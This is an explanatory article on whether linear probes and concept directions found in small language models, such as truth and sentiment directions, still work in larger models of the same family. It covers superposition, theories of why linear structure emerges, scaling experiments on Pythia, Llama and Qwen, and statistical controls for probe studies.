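# Does linear concept separability found in small language models persist as models grow?

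## What linear separability is and what it would mean for it to persist

A concept is linearly separable in a language model to the degree that a flat boundary divides the model's internal states for text that has the concept (true statements, for example) from its states for text that lacks it. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute between input and output, have found such boundaries for truth, sentiment, refusal and many other concepts. Most of these findings come from models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer. Experiments are needed to show whether the boundaries still exist, and are still useful, in the much larger models that companies also build.

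### Activations, width and depth

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Each layer in turn computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector that the layers update is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token, for one input, is called an activation.

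Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, worked with Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. It has 32 layers (its depth) and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers (its width), so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Braun recorded activations at layer 13, a relative depth of about 0.4 (13 divided by 32). Relative depth gives a rough way to match layers between models of different depths.

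Llama 2 is also a model family, which Meta released at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with broadly the same design and training data. If researchers repeat one measurement at each size, a trend across the sizes is better evidence about the effect of size than a comparison of unrelated models.

### Reading a concept with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers collect a language model's activations on labelled text, fit the probe's weights on part of the data (usually by logistic regression) and test them on the rest. This does not change the language model.

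There is also a method with no fitting at all. The difference-in-means direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept and μ⁻ the mean of those without it. Projecting an activation onto θ gives a score, just as a probe does.

A common measure for such scores is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means positive examples tend to score below negative ones.

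Take an imaginary model of width 2, and six statements:

| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| False | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| True | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| True | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True | (5, 4) | 5 | 1 |

The true statements have mean (3, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so θ is (1, 0) and a statement's score along θ is its first coordinate. The true statement scores higher in six of the nine possible true-false pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. A probe with weights (1, −1) gets 1.0, so the classes are perfectly separable, but the line through their means isn't perpendicular to the boundary between them. Braun draws a similar case, in which two clouds of activations overlap heavily along the difference-of-means line although a linear classifier splits them fairly well.

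This example does not necessarily show that the probe has found the concept and the difference in means has missed it. Some other feature (perhaps sentence length) spreads both classes along the diagonal, and the weights (1, −1) cancel it. These weights help classify statements, but they don't help change a false statement's activation into a true one's. Adding (1, 0) to any false activation gives exactly the activation of a true statement, so (2, 2) becomes (3, 2). Adding a multiple of (1, −1) gives a point that no statement in the set occupies. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a similar argument to explain why logistic regression can fail to recover the direction along which a model represents truth, even when its classifications are excellent.

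### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. It has roots in older work on word embeddings, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three claims that had been going under the one name:

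- the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen, all lie along one line;
- a linear probe can measure the concept;
- adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Their formal definition uses counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ in a single concept. A concept has a linear representation among the output words if the difference vectors of all its pairs are positive multiples of one vector. They then proved that the three claims fit together under certain assumptions and with a suitable rule for measuring angles and lengths, but the proof covers only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and they treat the mismatch as an open problem. The original definition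 also applied only to concepts with a natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended it in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* to other concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a linear direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of those features. Linear storage also doesn't guarantee that a probe can read a feature easily. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readability as separate assumptions. This distinction is useful if models use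 superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linear representation should specify the model, location in the network, feature and dataset it applies to. Such a claim persists if it is still true for a larger model of the same family, with the feature, dataset and relative depth unchanged.

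### Separable, but with no single direction

A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the model's activations for inputs with the concept from those for inputs without it. For the concept to have a direction, adding it must shift the activations by the same vector in every context. This can fail even when a linear probe classifies every example correctly.

Suppose that a model of width 2 puts all false statements at (0, 0), true plain statements at (2, 0) and true negated statements ("Paris is not in Spain") at (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 1 classifies everything correctly. But the step from false to true is (2, 0) for plain statements and (0, 2) for negated ones, and these are at right angles. A probe trained on plain statements alone would have weights (1, 0), which give every negated statement a score of 0, so its AUROC on negated statements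 would be 0.5. With equal numbers of each kind, the average of the two steps is (1, 1), and adding it to a false activation gives a point that matches neither kind of true statement.

Something close to this happens in practice. Marks and Tegmark found that at layer 12 of Llama 2 13B, true and false statements about the locations of cities separated along one axis, and the negations of those statements separated along a nearly perpendicular one. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y".

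The most systematic count comes from image models. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) examined 46 vision encoders for changes such as "two to three" or "clean to dirty", comparing different kinds of image, such as handwritten digits and raised fingers. It found a consistent direction above chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of image, and in 52.2% of tests across two kinds. Encoders with stronger structure within each kind also tended to share more of it between kinds. The percentages should not be applied to text, because these are not language models and the study approximated its counterfactual pairs by matching similar images. But they do show that a direction can be consistent within each kind of image without being consistent across kinds.

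### Why so much of the evidence comes from small models

Lee and colleagues mostly tabulate small open models, such as GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and the 7 to 13 billion parameter versions of Llama. The few exceptions include two 70 billion parameter Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

The reasons are mostly practical. A probe needs activations, and outside researchers can generally record those only if the developer has published the model's weights. Memory is also a constraint. At two bytes per parameter, a 7 billion parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card, while a 70 billion parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several. Braun ran the public weights of Llama 2 7B Chat on university servers, and chose that model to compare results with earlier studies of it. The thesis covers 36 behaviours and compares seven ways of writing the training prompts,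 and the computation needed for this much repetition rises quickly as models grow. Each study of a 7 billion parameter model probably also gives the next group a reason to use the same one, so that their results can be compared.

Whether the results carry over to larger models matters a good deal for representation engineering, the practice of monitoring or controlling a model through its activations. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) takes the linear representation hypothesis as the field's theoretical basis. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of the papers that use the term assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it on the model at hand. They point out that support for the hypothesis in one model does not guarantee that it holds in another with different data or a different architecture. A developer who validates a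 deception probe on a small model and then relies on the same recipe for a large one is assuming that the result carries over.

### Four senses of persistence

Linear separability can persist in a larger model in at least four senses, and a concept can remain separable in one sense but not in another.

The least demanding form of persistence is decodability, which means that a new probe trained on the larger model's activations for the same labelled text can separate the classes. The new boundary need not resemble the old one. Probe scores need careful interpretation, partly because a wider residual stream by itself gives a probe more dimensions in which to find a boundary. A score can also be low because the researcher chose the wrong label. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations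 reached only 62 to 75% accuracy for black versus white pieces, but 99% for "my piece" versus "your piece".

A probe generalises if it works on datasets other than the one it was trained on. This matters most for monitoring, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of lie in advance. Generalisation can also change with model size when decodability does not. In Llama 2 13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70 billion parameter model they separated along a common direction. Each set was separable on its own at both sizes, so a study that trained and tested probes within one set could have missed the change. A probe trained on one set should classify the other backwards in the 13B model and roughly correctly in the 70B model.

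Neither test shows that the model uses what the probe reads. To find out, researchers measure causal effect, most often by steering, which means adding a concept direction to the activations during a run and seeing whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this in Llama 2 13B, using directions learned from statements about cities to steer the model on statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means the intervention did nothing and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Logistic regression and difference-in-means probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well, but the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77.

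Braun found that behaviours whose activations separated better along the difference-of-means direction were easier to steer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link across several model families, but only as a correlation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which a steering vector's effect depends on how it projects onto the model's output vocabulary, so a concept can be present in the activations while its difference-of-means direction has little influence on the next word.

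Finally, correspondence is whether the larger model has the *same* direction as the small one. This is the hardest of the four to define, because models of different widths have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and there is no angle between a list of 4,096 numbers and a longer list. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that any such comparison needs an explicit map from one space to the other, even when the models have equal width.

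The six statements above show why. If a second model held the same information in different units, with the first coordinate of every activation doubled, the difference-in-means direction would change from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The probe weights that give every statement its old score would change from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles) would therefore drop from 0.71 to 0.45. Yao and colleagues conclude that a difference-in-means vector and a set of probe weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A researcher who wants to reuse a small model's direction in a large one therefore has to specify which of the two they are moving and what map they are using.

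## Why a larger model might separate concepts better or worse

A larger model in a family usually has a wider residual stream and more layers, and sometimes more training data. Each of these could change how well a flat boundary separates a concept, and not all of the changes would help. Researchers have several partial theories of why concepts become linearly separable, but few are meant to explain the effect of size, so predicting that effect from them often requires some inference.

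### Superposition and interference

Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so a probe for one feature also picks up a little of any others present in the same activation. Researchers call this interference.

Width reduces it. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is about 0.044 at width 512 and 0.014 at width 5,120. Suppose that a probe scores activations along one feature's own direction, that every active feature has strength 1, and that k other features are active. The feature adds 1 to the score, and the others add noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). These two numbers determine the AUROC:

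| Other features active (k) | Noise at width 512 | AUROC | Noise at width 5,120 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | above 0.999 | 0.06 | above 0.999 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.20 | above 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 1.98 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A wider model separates the concept better only if the number of features active at once grows more slowly than the width. If both grow tenfold, separation stays the same. In the top row, the noise falls by two thirds, but the AUROC barely changes because it was already almost at its maximum. A trained probe can do better than these figures by cancelling some of the interference, but extra width also helps it separate meaningless labels.

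Trained models don't have to use random directions, but they can't do much better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound on the largest overlap among ν unit vectors in m dimensions:

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

When ν is much larger than m, this lower bound is close to 1/√m. With 50,000 vectors at width 512, at least one pair must overlap by at least 0.044. The ideal arrangement, in which every pair overlaps by exactly the minimum, is possible only with m(m + 1)/2 vectors or fewer, which is about 131,000 at width 512 and 13 million at width 5,120.

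Liu and colleagues then trained a toy model to compress a long list of features into m numbers and reconstruct the list. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the model's weights. With little superposition, the model represented the most common features and left out the rest, so extra width mainly added rarer features. With strong superposition, it represented all of them, and the reconstruction error fell in proportion to 1/m unless the feature frequencies were very uneven. Rare features overlapped more than common ones, whose overlaps were near the minimum. A rare concept could therefore be missing from a small model, or present but noisy, depending on how much superposition the model has.

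In real models, Liu and colleagues examined the output matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Across the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this match as a reason to test whether interference predicts changes in error.

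The evidence is weaker for concepts than for tokens. A model family's vocabulary usually stays about the same size as its models grow, so comparing tokens across the family holds the number of features roughly constant. Nobody has held the number of concepts constant, and a larger model may well learn more of them. Liu and colleagues also observe that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to grow mostly in depth. If so, the benefit from width should shrink over that range.

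Extra width may not help much when a model has very many active features for its width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives a critical width that grows about linearly with the number of active features. Error depends only weakly on width below that threshold and falls as 1/width above it.

Wider models also have room for many more features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises constructions in which a network of width d computes with about d^1.5 features, or nearly d² if it applies a threshold after each stage, so ten times the width allows about 32 or 100 times as many features. If a larger model had 32 times as many features active at once, the noise in the calculation above would rise by a factor of √3.2, or about 1.8, and the concept would become harder to read. This is an extreme case, because the constructions assume that few features are active at once,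 but it shows that we can't predict from superposition alone whether separability rises or falls with size.

### Next-token prediction and gradient descent

Superposition explains how linear features can share a space, but not why they are linear. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive linearity from the way language models learn. They start with an imaginary language that has one token for each combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender, so it could be "king" or "queen".

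The model gives each context a vector f and each token a vector g. A token's probability is proportional to exp(f · g), so for any context

ln [p(queen) / p(king)] = f · (g_queen − g_king)

Suppose this ratio is the same in every context that leaves gender open, and that "woman" and "man" have the same ratio. Then g_queen − g_king and g_woman − g_man have the same dot product with the vector f of every such context. The two differences must therefore be the same vector within the space those context vectors span, so gender has a single direction there.

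The condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent, but real text often violates it. For example, a passage about Victorian Britain makes "queen" more likely without doing the same for "woman". Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument that doesn't need equal ratios. When the context determines a concept such as gender, every token with the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. A model of this form can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the relevant dot products. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on this kind of loss approaches the direction with the widest margin between the two classes. Because the two classes of context are the same for every pair, the differences within the pairs all approach the same direction.

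The theorem covers a simplified loss with two contexts whose vectors stay fixed. A companion theorem covers the case where the context vectors are also trained, but it assumes that all the vectors start at right angles to each other and have equal lengths.

Neither argument requires a minimum model size. In both, f and g are look-up tables with no layers or parameter count, so the arguments apply to any model that learns the probabilities well enough. In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts, the token differences for a single concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Using fewer dimensions than concepts weakened the alignment only slightly, while leaving out some combinations of concepts weakened it more. With 12 concepts, the average similarity was 0.90 for tokens and 0.55 for contexts.

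Alignment was much weaker in Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and compared the difference between their context vectors with the difference between the tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. They attribute the low values to the complexity of natural language and suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

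If larger models learn the probabilities better, this theory gives no reason to expect linearity to disappear as they grow. But it doesn't predict how fast linearity should improve, and it applies only to the final layer and to concepts that distinguish one next token from another.

### Memorisation first, truth later

Truth is a property of a whole statement rather than a single token, so it needs another explanation. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to track truth because false statements tend to appear together. In 2,913 news articles with labelled events, 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Detecting one false statement can therefore help a model predict the next statement.

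They tested the idea on sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In each sequence, both attributes were either correct or random. A one-layer transformer learned to do the following:

1. It uses the subject to retrieve the attribute it has memorised, and adds a vector for that attribute to the residual stream.
2. It subtracts a vector for the attribute that is actually there. In a true sequence the two largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than in a false sequence.
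3. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales vectors to a common length, enlarges the shorter vector relative to the longer one.

Suppose the true sequence's vector has length 2, the false one's has length 4, and both have a component of 1 that marks position in the sequence. After the model divides each vector by its length, this component is 0.5 in the true sequence and 0.25 in the false one, so a linear probe can separate them. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true first statement, which lowers its prediction error.

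The toy model needs normalisation to separate true pairs from false ones linearly. Before normalisation, each activation is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the attribute. The activations for the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore add up to the same total as those for the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no weighted sum of the coordinates can put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

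Separation also takes time to appear. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model of width 256 on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly separable only after about 7,500. Separation also appeared at the other widths and numbers of facts they tried, except at width 32. This suggests that separation requires a minimum model size, though one far below that of any useful language model.

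They then looked for the same pattern in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI released it with checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. Each input joined four statements, and a probe had to classify the context before the last statement as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
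| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Memorisation and separation both increased, but separation began long before memorisation levelled off, perhaps because training kept introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separation in Pythia, where it emerged gradually over many layers. Separation therefore appeared in both the toy model and the larger one, but apparently through different mechanisms. Two models may compute a concept differently even if a probe works on both.

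The two models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The probe's AUROC also fell by 0.05 between training steps 120,000 and 130,000 and then recovered, so a gap of that size between two models in a family could result from when training happened to stop.

The theory suggests that size could matter because a model can't compare a statement with a fact it hasn't learned. If larger models memorise more facts, their truth probes should work on more subjects, and the gain should be largest for obscure ones.

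### How often a fact appears in training

Memorisation depends on the training data as well as the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between countries and their capitals. They asked whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own recall of a relation. The map is

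o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject ("France") at a middle layer and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They estimated the matrix W and the offset b from eight examples of each relation. Their main score, causality, is the proportion of cases in which an edit based on the map makes the model give the object of a different example.

The map worked better for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Relations scored above 0.9 on causality once their subject-object pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Whether the model reached this count early or late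 in training made little difference.

If the frequency threshold falls as models grow, larger models should represent rarer relations linearly. Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to show whether it does. Only OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B belong to the same family, and GPT-J was trained on a different dataset. If all the models in a family train on the same text, each relation's frequency is the same for all of them, and only a change in the threshold could produce a trend. But if the larger models train on more text, frequency could produce a trend even if size had no effect.

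A model can also recall a fact without this kind of linear structure. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but the linear map for this relation scored 44% on causality. Those stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data, and it isn't clear how the model recalls them. A larger model could therefore be more accurate on rare facts without storing them in a form this method can find.

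These maps are more demanding than a probe for a yes-or-no concept, so the thresholds don't apply directly to such probes. The general pattern probably does, since common features also had the smallest overlaps in Liu and colleagues' toy model.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in image classifiers after very long training. The last-layer activations for each class shrink towards the class mean, and the means spread out at equal angles. Both changes make the classes easier to separate.

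Language models don't meet the usual conditions for neural collapse. Their classes are the possible next tokens, which far outnumber the dimensions of the model's representations and vary greatly in frequency. Identical contexts can have different continuations, and training stops long before the error reaches zero. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, tested whether a partial version appears anyway. They trained small models on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, widths from 64 to 1,024 and 1 to 12 layers.

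Their measure of collapse starts from the spread within two classes relative to the distance between their means:

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Wu and Papyan measure how tight classes are, giving extra weight to pairs of classes that lie close together. A lower value means tighter classes. As the models and the amount of training grew, classes became tighter, their means spread more evenly, and validation performance improved. The link between these changes in the classes and validation performance remained when they changed only the random seeds, so it wasn't purely a by-product of size.

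The result looks encouraging for concept probes because the same ratio affects how well a difference-in-means direction works. But the classes were tokens, and collapse could make other concepts harder to read. If a true statement and a false one are both followed by a full stop, complete collapse would move their activations to the same point and erase the difference in truth. Real models don't collapse completely, and middle layers may not be affected at all. A probe at the last layer could still get worse in a larger model at detecting concepts that don't affect the next token.

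### Results that would count against each account

Most of these theories are compatible with separability that improves with model size, so we would need more specific results than a rising probe score to choose between them.

| Account | Prediction as models grow | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition with a stable number of active features | Interference along a concept's direction falls roughly as 1/√width | Interference stays level or rises in wider models, although the number of active features is unchanged |
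| Superposition with more active features | Interference falls more slowly, or rises if active features outpace width | Interference falls as 1/√width even though active features grow as fast as width |
| Next-token prediction and gradient descent | Differences between matched token pairs stay aligned at every size | Alignment disappears above some size in a family that predicts text well |
| Truth co-occurrence | Truth becomes separable for more facts as the model memorises more | Probes separate true from false equally well for facts that the model has and hasn't learned |
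| Frequency in training data | Larger models need fewer co-occurrences to form a linear map | The threshold is the same or higher in larger models trained on the same text |
| Neural collapse | Next-token classes at the last layer become tighter relative to the distances between them | The ratio stops falling or rises in larger models with comparable training |

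## How to test whether model size matters

Each account above predicts how some measurement changes as models grow. A simple test is to measure how separable one concept is, on the same labelled text, at several model sizes, but width alone can raise or lower the result. Extra width helps a probe separate meaningless labels, as noted above, but it can also make a real concept harder to learn from a fixed number of examples.

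### One family at several sizes

A scale ladder is a set of models from one family, ordered by size, on which researchers repeat a measurement. The text, labels, type of probe and rule for tuning the probe should be the same at every size.

Pythia, the EleutherAI family that includes the 6.9B model described above, is one of the better families for testing whether size matters. It has eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, as *Hidden Holes* (2024) notes. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the family, reports that data order and architecture are consistent across sizes.

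| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 |

The models differ in more than size, though. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model, and EleutherAI trained it in a different 16-bit number format from the other seven, so a dip or jump at 1B may have nothing to do with size. Every model also trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The small models are therefore probably much closer to the limit of what they can learn, which could partly explain a trend across the family.

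Pythia's 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same number of layers but different widths, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of width. The 1B and 1.4B models differ in depth but not width, though their number formats also differ, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of depth. Researchers can also compare an early checkpoint of a large model with the final checkpoint of a smaller one, choosing the early checkpoint so that both predict text equally well. If a concept is equally separable in both, size probably matters mainly because larger models end up predicting text better.

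### What extra width does to a probe

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Suppose that N points in D dimensions are in general position, which means that no flat surface passes through more of them than it has to. A linear classifier with a threshold can then separate exactly

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

of the possible two-class labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put opposite corners in the same class.

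Dividing the count by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of at most D heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. For 2,000 points at width 512, the probability of at most 512 heads in 1,999 tosses is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. At width 5,120, the probability is 1. A linear probe would therefore almost never perfectly separate 2,000 randomly labelled activations in Pythia-70M, but would always separate them in Pythia-12B.

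The probability rises abruptly between those sizes. It is below 1 in 10²⁴ at width 768, 87% at width 1,024, and 100% from width 2,048 upwards. A study that reported only whether a boundary exists in its training data would find that labels assigned by coin toss become linearly separable somewhere between 160 million and 1 billion parameters.

Cover's count ignores how large the probe's weights have to be. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, derive a bound that takes weight size into account. It limits the Rademacher complexity of linear functions, a measure of how well they can fit noise. To compute this quantity, one labels N examples at random with +1 or −1, finds the function whose outputs agree best with the labels, and averages the agreement over many labellings. For normally distributed features and weight vectors no longer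 than L, the result is at most about

L√(D/N)

up to a constant factor. Going from width 512 to 5,120 multiplies the bound by √10, or about 3.2, so a researcher would need ten times as many examples to bring it back down. This is only an upper limit, and it assumes that every extra dimension adds as much variation as the others. In a more general form, the bound depends on the total length of the activations and not directly on their width. If a researcher rescales every activation to length 1, it becomes L/√N for any model.

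A probe can't predict random labels on new examples, so testing on new examples removes the advantage that width gives in fitting such labels. But the larger model may be at a disadvantage, because its probe has more weights to estimate from the same data. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights. In their idealised model, the number of examples affects accuracy on new data through the ratio N/D. They then trained probes on progressively smaller subsets of real data, in 12 combinations of language model, dataset and layer. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86.

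That figure is for the best-fitting penalty, and Gao and colleagues varied N but not D, so it is indirect evidence about width. The ratio may matter, and 2,000 examples provide 3.9 per dimension in Pythia-70M but only 0.39 in Pythia-12B.

### The measure can decide the result

A researcher also has to choose what to measure. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses a separation score that needs no probe:

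S = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ / √(½(tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻))

The numerator is the distance between the class means. The denominator measures the overall spread within the classes, where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and the trace (tr) of each is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. Henry warns that S may not track linear separability, because it uses the total spread rather than the spread along the direction that separates the classes.

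Suppose that the D dimensions of the residual stream are independent, that each has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and that the concept shifts the mean by 0.05 in every dimension. The distance between the means is 0.05√D and the overall spread is √D, so their ratio, S, is 0.05 at any width. But a probe can add up the small shifts along the best direction, where the means are 0.05√D standard deviations apart. That distance is 1.13 at width 512 and 3.58 at width 5,120. The best possible accuracy is the normal cumulative probability of half that distance, so it rises from 71% to 96%. A study of these models would therefore find a large effect of size if it measured probe accuracy, but none if it measured S.

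If the concept shifts one dimension by 2 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged, the best possible accuracy is 84% at any width. S still falls as width grows, because the extra dimensions add spread without adding signal.

| Shift in the mean | Width | S | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of a direction estimated from 1,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every dimension | 512 | 0.050 | 71% | 66% |
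| 0.05 in every dimension | 5,120 | 0.050 | 96% | 91% |
| 2 in one dimension | 512 | 0.088 | 84% | 81% |
| 2 in one dimension | 5,120 | 0.028 | 84% | 70% |

The last column shows the accuracy of a difference-in-means direction on new examples. When the concept lies in one dimension, accuracy falls by 11 points between the two widths, even though the concept is equally separable at both, because each extra dimension adds a little noise to the estimated direction. With 10,000 examples per class at width 5,120, accuracy would return to 81%.

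The table gives the true values of S, without sampling error. With 1,000 examples per class, sampling error alone would give an S of about 0.045 for a concept that doesn't exist, nearly as high as the 0.05 in the first two rows. Researchers who use the score should therefore also compute it with shuffled labels.

The choice of method changes the trend in real models too. Gao and colleagues ran several methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On a sentiment dataset, accuracy at the best layer was 93.7%, 94.6% and 94.8% for their tuned probe, and 91.4%, 92.0% and 89.4% for a difference-in-means direction. On a hate speech dataset, the tuned probe rose from 74.1% to 75.2% to 75.9%, but a logistic probe whose penalty they set in advance by a fixed rule fell from 71.3% to 69.1% to 68.3%. A researcher who had used only that logistic probe might have concluded that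 larger Qwen models represent hate speech less linearly, but the better explanation is that the penalty suited the larger models less well.

### Controls

Each control rules out a different way for a probe to succeed without the concept, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

*New examples.* Test examples should differ from training examples in more than wording. If the training set contains a statement about Paris and the test set contains a near copy, the probe can succeed by detecting Paris instead of the concept. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed the code model OpenCoder-1.5B for Python constructs, such as the word "for" when it begins a loop. He generated prompts from templates and kept all prompts from the same template on one side of the train-test split.

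One test is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure, including any tuning and choice of layer, and measure accuracy on new examples. Accuracy should be close to 50%. Repeating the test many times gives the range of scores to expect when there is no concept to find. *Excess Separability* (Florian Braun, 2026) compared this test with a bootstrap that resamples the test items but keeps the fitted probe. In simulations with no real difference between the classes, the bootstrap gave false positives up to 9% of the time and the shuffling test 2%, because the bootstrap leaves out the variation from fitting the probe.

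Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to distinguish what the activations encode from what a probe can learn by itself. For a probe that classifies words, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that memorises the words can predict these labels in new sentences, which it couldn't do if the labels were fully shuffled. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For truth probes, one could give each city a random label and test on new statements about the same cities. Wider activations may make individual cities easier to recognise, so accuracy on the real task could rise with model size while selectivity stays flat or falls.

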